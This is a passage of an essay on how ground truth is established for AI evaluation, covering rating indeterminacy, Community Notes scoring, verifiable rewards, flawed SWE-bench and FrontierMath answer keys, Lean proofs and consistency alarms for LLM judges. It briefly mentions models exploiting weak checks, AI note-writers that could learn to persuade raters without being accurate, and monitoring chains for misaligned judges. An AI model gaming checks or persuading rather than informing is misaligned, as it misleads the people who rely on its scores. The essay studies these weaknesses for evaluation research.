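Högberg and colleagues are right that a score means little unless we know what the labels are for. If a rover can drive over one grade of bedrock but not another, a map that shows only "bedrock" is useless for steering it, even though the map scored 92%. But the two labels don't conflict, because a patch of ground can be both "fractured bedrock" and "bedrock", just as an animal can be both a spaniel and a dog. Although people chose the categories, whether solid rock lies under a particular pixel doesn't depend on that choice, and a labeller who marks a sand ripple as bedrock is wrong under either scheme. So even if people construct every answer key, many items can still have one correct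 answer once the question is fixed.

### Forced choices and acceptable answers

Even when the question is fixed, a person may think two answers are reasonable. A rater asked whether a chatbot's reply is toxic may think that a strict reader would say yes, that a relaxed one would say no, and that the instructions don't decide between them. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Most labelling tasks use forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, meaning every option the rater considers reasonable.

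Here is how the difference can mislead a developer. Ten people rate a reply that teases a user about a spelling mistake. When they must choose, three pick "toxic" and seven pick "not toxic". The company's policy is to hide a reply if at least half of raters would accept "toxic" as a reasonable description. Let *p* be the share who picked "toxic", and let β be the share of the others who would also have accepted it. Then the share who find "toxic" acceptable is

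$$p + \beta(1 - p)$$

If β is zero, the share is 30% and the company shows the reply. If three of the seven would also have accepted "toxic", β is 3/7, the share is 60%, and the company hides it. The votes are the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from them whether its policy requires hiding the reply.

Suppose that β is 3/7 and the company is choosing between two machine judges, each of which it runs ten times. Judge A picks "toxic" three times and never rates both answers reasonable. Judge B picks "toxic" five times and, in one other run, accepts it as reasonable without picking it. Judge A matches the human votes exactly, so it scores higher in the usual validation. But it accepts "toxic" in only 30% of runs, so it would show the reply. Judge B accepts "toxic" in 60% of runs and would hide the reply, as the people would.

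Guerdan and colleagues tested this with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The usual validation, based on forced choices, selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by the team's own method. The machine judges also differed in how they handled doubtful cases. On a task about the fluency of summaries, the estimated β ranged from 0.1 for one judge to 0.53 for another.

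The 31% is the largest gap the researchers report, and it depends on an assumption about β. The human ratings in their datasets were forced choices, so they did not know the human raters' true β and tried a range of values taken from the machine judges. When β was below about 0.2, a method that compared the full spread of forced choices did nearly as well as theirs. The size of the problem in an ordinary project is therefore uncertain, but a developer can measure it with a little extra rating. In the experiments, about 100 items rated in both ways were enough to recover most of the benefit. Writing better instructions, or adding a clearly defined "maybe", would remove some of the indeterminacy before anyone starts rating.

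### How many people to ask

A dataset can preserve the spread of answers only if it collects enough of them. If 30% of readers would call a comment toxic and a developer asks five of them at random, all five will say "not toxic" about 17% of the time, and a majority will say "toxic" about 16% of the time. With 15 readers, the chance that all of them say "not toxic" falls to about 0.5%. In Aroyo and Welty's experiment on a medical task, the pattern of answers stopped changing at about 15 workers per sentence, although they expected the number to differ in other subjects.

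Most developers use between one and five raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google study of whether a fixed budget is better spent on more items or on more raters per item. With a budget of 1,000 ratings, a developer can ask one person about each of 1,000 comments or 20 people about each of 50. The researchers built a simulator from real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related posts. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the raters per item from one to 500. In each simulation, one of two models was really better, and they checked whether the test reliably detected the difference.

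The best division of ratings between items and raters depended on how the test scored the models. If it measured agreement with the majority label, adding items helped more than adding raters. If it measured how well a model matched the full range of human answers, adding raters helped more, and a reliable result often took more than ten raters per item. With the right division, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

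The advice to use more than ten raters is for developers who have already decided that the range of opinion matters. It is also about whether a second team would get the same result, but a team that recruits from the same pool will reproduce any bias in it.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

When a claim is politically contested, asking more people may only show which side has more supporters online. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, tries to avoid this without appointing experts. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X looks for notes to publish that people with different viewpoints consider helpful, rather than choosing those with the most votes.

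X has made its scoring code public. In the basic version, the code predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, on a scale from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings and $i_u$ reflects how generous the user is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is large when both are far out on the same side. The system finds the positions that best explain which users rated the same notes the same way, without any data on how users vote in elections. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and X shows the note to everyone if $i_n$ reaches 0.40.

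Suppose the baseline is 0.3, all users are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Everyone at +1 rates a note helpful (1), and everyone at −1 rates it unhelpful (0). An $i_n$ of 0.2 and an $f_n$ of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. With that $i_n$, the note stays hidden. The same numbers fit if 90 of 100 raters are on the side that likes the note, so 90% approval isn't enough to publish it. A second note with an average rating of 0.8 from each side has an $f_n$ of 0 and an $i_n$ of 0.5, so X publishes it even though its approval rate is lower.

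The real calculation also penalises large values, and it penalises $i_n$ more heavily than the viewpoint terms. So when either could explain a note's ratings, the calculation usually fits them with the viewpoint terms. X has since added models and checks to this basic formula.

The argument for the rule is that people with opposite political biases are unlikely to make the same politically motivated mistake. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than the same number of votes from one side. But they can still share mistakes that have nothing to do with politics, as doctors did about stomach ulcers.

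Outside checks suggest that the published notes are mostly sound, at least on the subjects researchers have examined. A 2024 research letter in *JAMA* judged about 97% of 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Notes also reduce sharing. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed about 40,000 posts and estimated that after a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than it would have without one. Over the post's whole life, the reduction in reposts was only about 12%, because much of the sharing happened before the note was published.

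Many useful notes never appear. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, looked at 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. X wasn't showing the notes to all users on 209 of them. The rule makes this failure likely, because when one side is right about a fact that the other finds unwelcome, a correct note may get support from only one side and stay hidden. The absence of a note is therefore poor evidence that a post is true.

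In 2025, X began to let AI programs write notes. People still rate these notes, which have to pass the same test of agreement across viewpoints. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed also using the ratings to train the programs. They warned that such programs could learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate, and could produce more notes than volunteers have time to assess. Requiring agreement between opposing groups might not catch a persuasive error, since it could convince both groups.

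### Acting on several answers

A filter has to either show or hide a comment that 30% of people find toxic. Someone must choose a rule for turning people's answers into that decision, because the answers alone don't determine the rule. Kucharski describes two ways to choose a single target openly. A developer can train a system to copy one named expert, as an investment firm might copy its economist's reading of the news. Or the developer can define the consensus as the target. This made sense for LIBOR, an interest rate calculated by averaging banks' own estimates, because traders were trying to predict that average. His third option is to predict the whole spread of answers, which postpones the decision.

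Postponing it can be useful, because the right decision may depend on how bad each mistake is. If showing a toxic comment is twice as bad as hiding a harmless one, hiding a comment is worthwhile whenever the probability that it is toxic exceeds one third. A children's website and a historical archive can apply different thresholds to the same stored answers, which they could not do with only the majority label.

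But a share of votes isn't always a probability. If 30% of a forum's users find a comment hurtful, it will probably hurt about 30% of its readers. A mushroom, though, is either poisonous or not, and if 30% of foragers think it is, their votes are only evidence. A system that tells people what they can eat shouldn't aim to predict the spread of opinion.

Some disagreement also comes from mistakes. An annotator may click at random or overlook the word "will" in an article about 400 job cuts. If developers treated every disagreement as a difference in perspective, they would have no reason to correct these mistakes.

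One way to separate the two is to ask the same person again. Högberg and colleagues note that radiologists sometimes give different assessments of the same image on different occasions. If a radiologist sees a tumour on Monday but not on Friday, the two answers don't reflect different outlooks. Another way is to let annotators see each other's reasons. An annotator who missed the word "will" would probably withdraw the label once a colleague pointed it out. An annotator who understands the point but still thinks that announcing a cut amounts to making one may be using "cut" in a looser sense, and clearer instructions could settle which sense the task requires.

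Munir and colleagues report that people judging hate speech in conflict zones disagreed on up to 71% of it, and that discussion among local experts could bring out context that a single label leaves out. But people sometimes give in to a confident colleague, so developers who use discussion should keep the first answers as well as the final ones.

Deciding whom to ask is harder. Any spread of answers comes from a group that somebody picked. The photographs in ImageNet, a widely used dataset for image recognition, were labeled by about 49,000 workers in 167 countries, but the crowd's size and variety don't show that it was right for any particular use. A developer who wants to know whether a joke about stammering is offensive may decide to ask people who stammer. Someone must then decide who belongs to that group, how to find them, and how much their answers should count against everyone else's,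 so the regress returns as a dispute about whose answers count. The method that Aroyo and Welty used to remove bad workers raises the same problem. It keeps an unusual reading if a few others in the crowd share it, but a person who is alone in noticing something looks just like a person who isn't paying attention.

Sometimes the question determines whom to ask. If a label is supposed to predict whether a comment would hurt members of a forum, the right people to ask are members of that forum, and ordinary statistical methods are enough to draw a random sample of them. When the question doesn't specify a group, Högberg and colleagues recommend building several answer keys and comparing the results. In the experiment with different panels, changing the membership altered 14% of the decisions about toxicity. The other 86% could be made without settling which panel was right, although the panels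 could all have shared a mistake. For the 14% that changed, a developer has to choose a panel and give reasons, which the people left out can dispute.

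## The view that tests, proofs and outcomes should replace human judgement

A developer can test a sorting program by running it on a list and seeing whether the numbers come out in order, without choosing a panel to judge it. Critics of human labels want AI training and grading to rely on verifiable checks like this wherever possible, and to use votes only for questions that have no such check.

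Checks are attractive partly because a computer can repeat them a million times at little cost and get the same result. A check can also be right when most people are wrong. In 1980, a record of which ulcer patients relapsed after antibiotics would have been evidence against what most specialists believed. Checks can also be used on work that few people can judge. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that mathematical answers can be verified automatically, even though the hardest problems extend to the frontier of human knowledge.

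People decide what to check, so tests, proofs and outcomes still depend on human judgement. This is a problem for a foundationalist who hopes that the regress of evaluators stops at these checks because they need no further support. A specification is the written statement of what a check is meant to test, such as "put the numbers in ascending order". It may leave out something people care about, and the check may not match it.

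### Rewarding answers that pass

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. If people or a machine judge decide the rewards, the model learns to produce what they approve of. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses a check instead:

1. The developer picks a problem that has a check, such as an equation with a known solution.
2. The model writes several answers to it.
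3. A program runs the check on each answer and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the answers that passed more likely and the others less likely.

In one common version, the size of the adjustment for answer *i* depends on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two answers out of eight pass, each of them gets about +1.73 and each of the other six gets about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem.

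The developer doesn't have to supply a worked solution. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had used this method to raise a model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without first training the model on human examples of reasoning.

The reward depends only on the result of the check, so a model that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one that reasoned correctly. Models can also learn to exploit a weak check, and a faulty check can give the wrong reward even when the model isn't exploiting it.

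### What a program test settles

A program test runs code on chosen inputs and settles whether the results match the expected ones. Someone still has to choose the inputs and decide what results to expect. A sorting program can pass every test and still fail on a list with repeated numbers if nobody thought to test one.

SWE-bench, a well-known test of programming ability, consists of bug reports and feature requests that people had already resolved in 12 open-source projects. The model gets the description of the issue and the code as it stood at the time, but not the tests. Its changes must pass tests that failed on the old code without breaking anything that worked before. In 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

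The engineers missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

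In 35.5% of them, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. One task asked for a tool to read a certain kind of annotation in Python code. The tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer had used, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single fault in a root-finding function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three, and models often failed because they repaired only the one described.

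The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited problems, which were chosen because models failed them. A test that rejects correct programs makes models fail, so flawed problems should be more common in this group than among all 500. The flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the full set, and the other 362 problems could contain more. Selecting problems this way is also a poor method for finding tests that are too lenient, because models easily pass a test that accepts wrong programs, so its problem was unlikely to be selected.

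Faulty tests can do more harm in training than in grading. Suppose a developer used the `get_annotation` test as a reward, and the model wrote eight working programs, only one of which used that name. By the formula above, that program would get about +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The model would learn to guess the function name a programmer had chosen, and the developer could mistake its rising score for progress.

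Some models may have passed tests without having to guess requirements missing from the task descriptions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter.

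OpenAI advised developers to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, who had audited the whole set, estimated that between 15% and 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

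The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on those 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound one would score only about 70%, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Lenient tests, memory or lucky guesses about hidden requirements could explain some of these passes. The score was computed without human judgement, but it was still hard to interpret, and people had to find out why. The engineers and the agents also differed by 49 tasks, so we don't know exactly how unreliable the tests were.

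### Answer keys for hard mathematics

In mathematics the check can be much simpler. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems, each with a definite answer such as a number or a formula. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the check compares this with a stored answer, which a mathematician still had to work out.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that a thorough human review would follow. According to the result published in June, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a combined 42%.

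This error rate is no better than that of many labelling projects, and a wrong answer in the key penalises a model for being right. But a mathematician who suspects that the stored answer is wrong can usually work through the problem and show others which step fails, whereas an annotator who objects to a label of "toxic" often has nothing comparable to point to.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Much of mathematics consists of proofs, which can't be checked by comparing a number with a known answer. When OpenAI presented its model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it said that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

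Of the checks that people use, proof checking in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, leaves the least room for opinion. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a precise notation, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), this establishes that the proof proves the proposition as Lean has interpreted it, relative to the definitions and axioms in use. The reader doesn't have to trust the author, even if the author is an AI model that is usually wrong.

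Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. It can be stated as "for every number *N* there is a larger number *p* such that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime." Someone might instead write "for every *N* there is a larger *p* such that, if *p* is prime, then *p* + 2 is prime." This sounds similar but is trivially true, because you can pick any larger *p* that isn't prime, and the "if" never applies. The proof checker Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof wouldn't establish anything about twin primes.

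Mistakes of this kind are common even among careful people. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems from a leading journal that a team translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI models then audited the translations repeatedly and found mistakes in 11, which the team confirmed and fixed. In another seven cases, the original journal paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A larger collection of formal conjectures had 3,604 statements by October 2026 and had needed 511 fixes for mistranslation.

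A second question arises when a Lean proof accompanies a written one. A reader may take the Lean version as evidence that the written argument is sound, but it needn't be the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a small theorem:

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever } x \ge -1$$

They gave a chatbot a false proof that factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This factorisation is wrong because at $x = 0$ it equals −1, while the expression equals 1. They asked the chatbot to write this argument as a Lean proof. It instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted that proof, although the argument Lean was supposed to verify was wrong.

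Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a much more important proof. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can, along with a Lean version. One step of the written paper limits the size of one function using four more derivatives of another function than the result has. The closest step in the Lean version uses five, so it is a weaker result, and its proof is different. Another estimate in the paper also has a different form in Lean and is proved differently.

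Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but make no claim about whether the written proof is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean version may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the flow can break down, but someone who wants to use a step from the written paper in later work has to check that step separately.

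Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because the task is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is because the meaning of a text can depend on unsolved mathematics. For example, "the smallest odd perfect number" refers to something only if an odd perfect number exists, and nobody knows whether one does. Their conclusion applies to a program that handles every possible text. Human translators don't meet that standard either, but they can still check a particular theorem carefully.

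### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

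About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. For the rest, mathematicians had only the written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, one because a sign error had invalidated its argument and two because they depended on that manuscript. According to Mint, OpenAI also revised 14 others to address problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

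By late November mathematicians still had no overall verdict. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that lacked a Lean proof. Three withdrawals in 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that somebody had found and couldn't repair.

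AI systems can also review proofs written in ordinary language, but then the reader again depends on a machine judge's opinion. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a review tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and experts later confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, three leading AI systems found nothing wrong with an early draft of a proof in twelve rounds of review, and OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. Rerunning Lean on a proof it has accepted adds no information, but favourable AI reviews are only evidence, and in this case twelve rounds of them were misleading.

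A Lean proof may cover only part of a result. One of the October manuscripts gives a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Irving Kaplansky, an algebraic system in which two elements multiply to 1 in one order but not in the other. If correct, the counterexample also settles a famous question about whether every group is sofic, meaning that it can be approximated by finite groups in a certain sense. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, notes that the Lean statement doesn't include this consequence. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), which builds on OpenAI's formal results, sets a good example by listing which of its own claims Lean has checked and which it hasn't. The claim about soficity is again among those not checked.

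OpenAI has since claimed a result about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that five physicists are keeping it private until they are convinced it is correct. For now, everyone else has to rely on the physicists' judgement.

### Measurements of the physical world

A measurement seems closer to the original meaning of ground truth than any test or proof. If a model predicts that a new alloy will melt at 900 degrees, someone can heat a sample to check. The measurement settles what the instrument read for that sample, but people still have to decide what the reading means and whether it measures the quantity they care about.

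The ulcer treatments show why the choice of what to measure matters. Rewarding a model for recommending whatever healed the ulcer by the end of treatment would have trained it to recommend acid-suppressing drugs. If the reward had depended on whether the ulcer came back, antibiotics would have done better. Neither outcome depends on anyone's opinion, but a person had to decide that patients want to stay well, and wait long enough to find out whether they had.

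People can also dispute what a reading means. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. Software had identified the products from the patterns made by X-rays passing through the powder. A group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought that in many cases the robots had made a known material in which different metals occupy the same positions at random, instead of the orderly crystal the researchers had predicted. The X-ray readings weren't in doubt, but the software's interpretation of them was too generous.

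### Forecasts that come due

A forecast about a future event has an answer that nobody can put in the key in advance. This also makes it hard for a model to have memorised the answer. The usual way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the average score is

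$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. One event can't show whether 70% was the right forecast, but a hundred forecasts of 70% can, because about 70 of the events should happen.

An outcome settles a forecast only if people agree on what happened. In 2025 people traded more than $200 million on Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, over whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would be photographed or filmed wearing a suit by 30 June. Under the rules, a consensus of credible reporting would decide the answer. On 24 June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket with matching trousers, and several news organisations called it a suit. Others said it wasn't one, because the jacket looked more like military or casual wear.

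Polymarket leaves disputes like this to a vote by people who hold a digital token called UMA. In July they decided that the answer was "no". Voters on the losing side forfeit a small part of their holdings to those on the winning side, so each voter had a reason to predict how the others would vote. Token holders could also bet on the question itself. The market was supposed to replace opinion with an outcome, but the outcome was decided by a weighted vote among people with money at stake.

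Everyone could see what he was wearing, so more photographs wouldn't have helped. The question left open whether a suit needs a certain kind of lapel or only a matching jacket and trousers, and English speakers don't all use the word the same way. A better specification would have named someone to decide or listed the features that counted. Most forecasting questions don't have this problem. The temperature an airport recorded at noon can be looked up without a vote, and questions about elections usually close without a dispute.

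The claim about the 400 jobs could also become a forecast. In March, a developer might ask a model for the probability that the firm will employ at least 400 fewer people at the end of the year, and check the payroll in January. The developer would first have to decide whether temporary workers count and how to treat people who leave by choice, and would then wait nine months for a single reward.

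### Rubrics as a halfway case

Many answers can't be run or measured, but they have features that are fairly easy to recognise. A rubric is a list of such features with points attached. It replaces the question "Is this good medical advice?" with narrower ones, such as "Does the reply tell the user to call an ambulance?"

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this idea to chatbots that answer health questions. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. For each conversation, the physicians listed what a good reply should contain or avoid and gave each item between −10 and +10 points. A machine judge decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned.

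Suppose a physician writes a rubric for replies to a user who describes chest pain. A reply earns 10 points for advising emergency help and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and loses 6 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. A reply that advises emergency help but also recommends a drug, and asks nothing, earns 10 − 6 = 4 points out of 15, or 27%. A second physician who deducted 10 points for the drug recommendation would give the same reply 0%. The two physicians would agree about what the reply contains and disagree only about how much the drug recommendation should count against it.

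OpenAI used agreement among physicians to check part of the rubric. It wrote 34 criteria for especially important behaviour, and attached one to a conversation only if several physicians agreed it applied. Most of the rubric's criteria didn't go through this step. OpenAI also had physicians decide whether replies met the 34 criteria, and compared their decisions with the machine judge's. In five of the seven subject areas, the machine judge matched the physicians' decisions better than the average physician did.

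This is good evidence that the machine judge can apply the criteria, but not that the criteria are the right ones. The evidence for that is still that physicians agreed. A rubric can also miss a fault that nobody expected, so a reply loses no points for dangerous advice that isn't on the list. But a rubric makes disagreement easier to find. Another doctor can read the item about allergies, say that 6 points is too few and explain why, which is harder to do with an overall mark of seven out of ten.

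### From the answer to the specification

Verifiable checks move the regress from the answer to the specification, and to whether the check matches the specification, but they don't end it. Someone has to validate the tests in SWE-bench, and then someone has to decide which count of broken tasks to believe, 200 or 249. The vote on Zelensky's clothes shows that a badly worded question can bring back all the problems of consensus labels.

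The move is still progress in most cases. People can check a specification once and use it to grade any number of answers, so they can take the time to check it well. It is also often much shorter than the answers. *Studying proof data with proof theory* describes an argument by Kallel and El Louadi that the statements a person has to audit are only a small fraction of a kernel-checked proof. A mathematician who would need months to read a long proof might read the theorem and its definitions in days.

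Mistakes are also easier to prove. If a single working program fails a test, the test is too strict, and an engineer can demonstrate this to colleagues who thought the test was fine. Similarly, the clocks in Weber's experiment were four hours apart whatever anyone believed about gravitational waves. The audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath look embarrassing partly because people were able to find the errors. A dataset of comments labelled for toxicity could be just as bad without anyone being able to prove it.

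However, a mistake in a specification affects every answer graded against it. Five annotators who misread an article may do so in different ways, and some of their errors cancel out. If a test requires the name `get_annotation`, it fails even correct programs that use another name, and running it more often doesn't help. Developers may also be slower to suspect the score because it comes from a computer and is repeatable. SWE-bench Verified was in wide use for about a year and a half before OpenAI published its audit.

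How much the move helps therefore depends on how hard the specification is to get right. Lean almost removes the second gap, since its kernel reliably checks the formal statement, but people must still judge whether that statement matches what they meant. Program tests leave both gaps, because the description may be vague and the tests may not match it. With a rubric for medical advice, most of the difficulty is deciding what to include.

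### How many questions have a check

Nobody seems to have counted what share of important questions have a verifiable check, and the answer would depend on what counts as important. OpenAI's choices suggest that the share is limited. After finding many faults in its programming tests, OpenAI pointed to GDPVal as a better model. In GDPVal, professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers as a whole, an approach OpenAI called resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Programming is among the easiest work to test automatically, so the case for human graders should be stronger in law, teaching or management.

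More questions have parts that a developer can check. A program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist, so a reader can concentrate on whether they support the argument. For other questions, the check comes too late to be useful. We could find out whether a school reform raises pupils' earnings at age forty, but someone choosing a reform this year can't wait for the result.

Developers can also replace a question with one that is easier to check. For example, a program can't test whether a comment is hurtful, but it can check whether forum members report it. Reports may be a good guide if members report what upsets them, but a bad one if the people insulted most often have stopped reporting. Somebody has to ask the members to find out which is true of a particular forum.

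The same limits apply to the news summary. A program can confirm that the number 400 appears in the article, but neither that check nor the firm's payroll can show whether the article supports the claim. Someone has to read the sentence about the announcement and decide what it implies.

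## The view that judges can be checked by consistency alone

When no test, proof or outcome can check an answer, a developer can still compare judges with each other. Suppose two machine judges each mark the same 100 news summaries right or wrong, and they disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong on each of those 30, so at least one judge has made 15 or more errors. The developer can work this out without reading any of the summaries. If the judges had agreed on all 100, they would have the same score, but it could be anything from 0 to 100.

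In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) bases a method on this difference. He calls the regress of evaluators the problem of infinite monitoring chains and thinks contradictions can relieve it. He uses disagreement only to reject judges and, unlike a coherentist, does not count agreement in their favour. He had already conceded in his 2023 paper that nobody can establish that an evaluation is true without the answer key.

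### No-knowledge alarms

The method works as follows:

1. The developer sets a standard, for example that each judge must be right on more than half of the items of every label.
2. The developer counts how often each judge gave each label.
3. The developer supposes that the unknown answer key contains a certain number of each label. This is a key summary.
4. The developer lists the scores that each judge could have, given that summary and the counts.
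5. The developer repeats this for every possible summary. If no summary lets all the judges meet the standard, the alarm goes off.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) illustrates the fourth step with a ten-item test. Suppose a judge marks four claims "supported" and six "not supported". An evaluation of this judge has three numbers: how many claims are really supported, how many of those the judge got right, and how many of the unsupported claims it got right. Before anyone looks at the judge's verdicts, there are 286 possible evaluations.

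The judge can't be right about more than four supported claims or more than six unsupported ones, which leaves 210. There is also an equality. The judge marked every supported claim either "supported", correctly, or "not supported", wrongly. If $Q$ is the number of supported claims, $R_s$ the number of those it got right and $R_u$ the number of unsupported claims it got right, then

$$Q = R_s + (6 - R_u)$$

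$R_s$ can take five values and $R_u$ seven, and together they fix $Q$, so 35 evaluations remain. The paper also prints 285 and 235 for the first two counts, but these are slips. For example, the equality rules out an evaluation in which the judge got three of seven supported claims right and one unsupported claim right. The judge gave six "not supported" verdicts, so if only one was right, the other five were on supported claims. It would then have got two of the seven supported claims right, not three.

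The 35 include a perfect judge and a judge that is wrong about everything, so one judge's counts can't set off the alarm, but two judges' counts can. Suppose judge A marks eight of the ten claims "supported" and judge B marks only two. A gave two verdicts of "not supported", so it can be right on more than half of the unsupported claims only if there are at most three of them. Likewise, B meets the standard only if at most three claims are supported. Both judges could therefore meet the standard only if there were at most six claims. There are ten, so at least one judge falls short, whatever the key contains.

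Judges' totals can match even when their verdicts on individual items conflict. If two judges each mark 50 of 100 summaries "right" but never the same ones, their totals are consistent with both being perfect. But they disagree on every summary, so they make 100 errors between them. The fuller version of the method therefore also counts how often each combination of verdicts occurs on the same item.

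### The MT-Bench demonstration

Corrada-Emmanuel tried the alarm on 25 MT-Bench comparisons of chatbot replies, in which a grader chooses model a, model b or a tie. The two graders were GPT-4 and the combined vote of MT-Bench's creators. A separate vote by human experts served as the answer key for checking the result. One grader chose model a 5 times, model b 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose model a 4 times, model b 18 times and a tie 3 times.

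His two papers attribute these counts to different graders. The tables in *No-Knowledge Alarms* list 5, 10 and 10 as GPT-4's counts, while *Logical Consistency* attributes them to MT-Bench's creators. The individual grades listed in *Logical Consistency* support its attribution.

He reports that no answer key would let both graders be right on more than half of every label, and the second paper lowers the limit to 46%. The printed counts don't support either figure. Consider a key with 6 verdicts for model a, 15 for model b and 4 ties. These scores are then possible:

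| Grader's counts (a, b, tie) | Right on model a | Right on model b | Right on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 10 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 4 |
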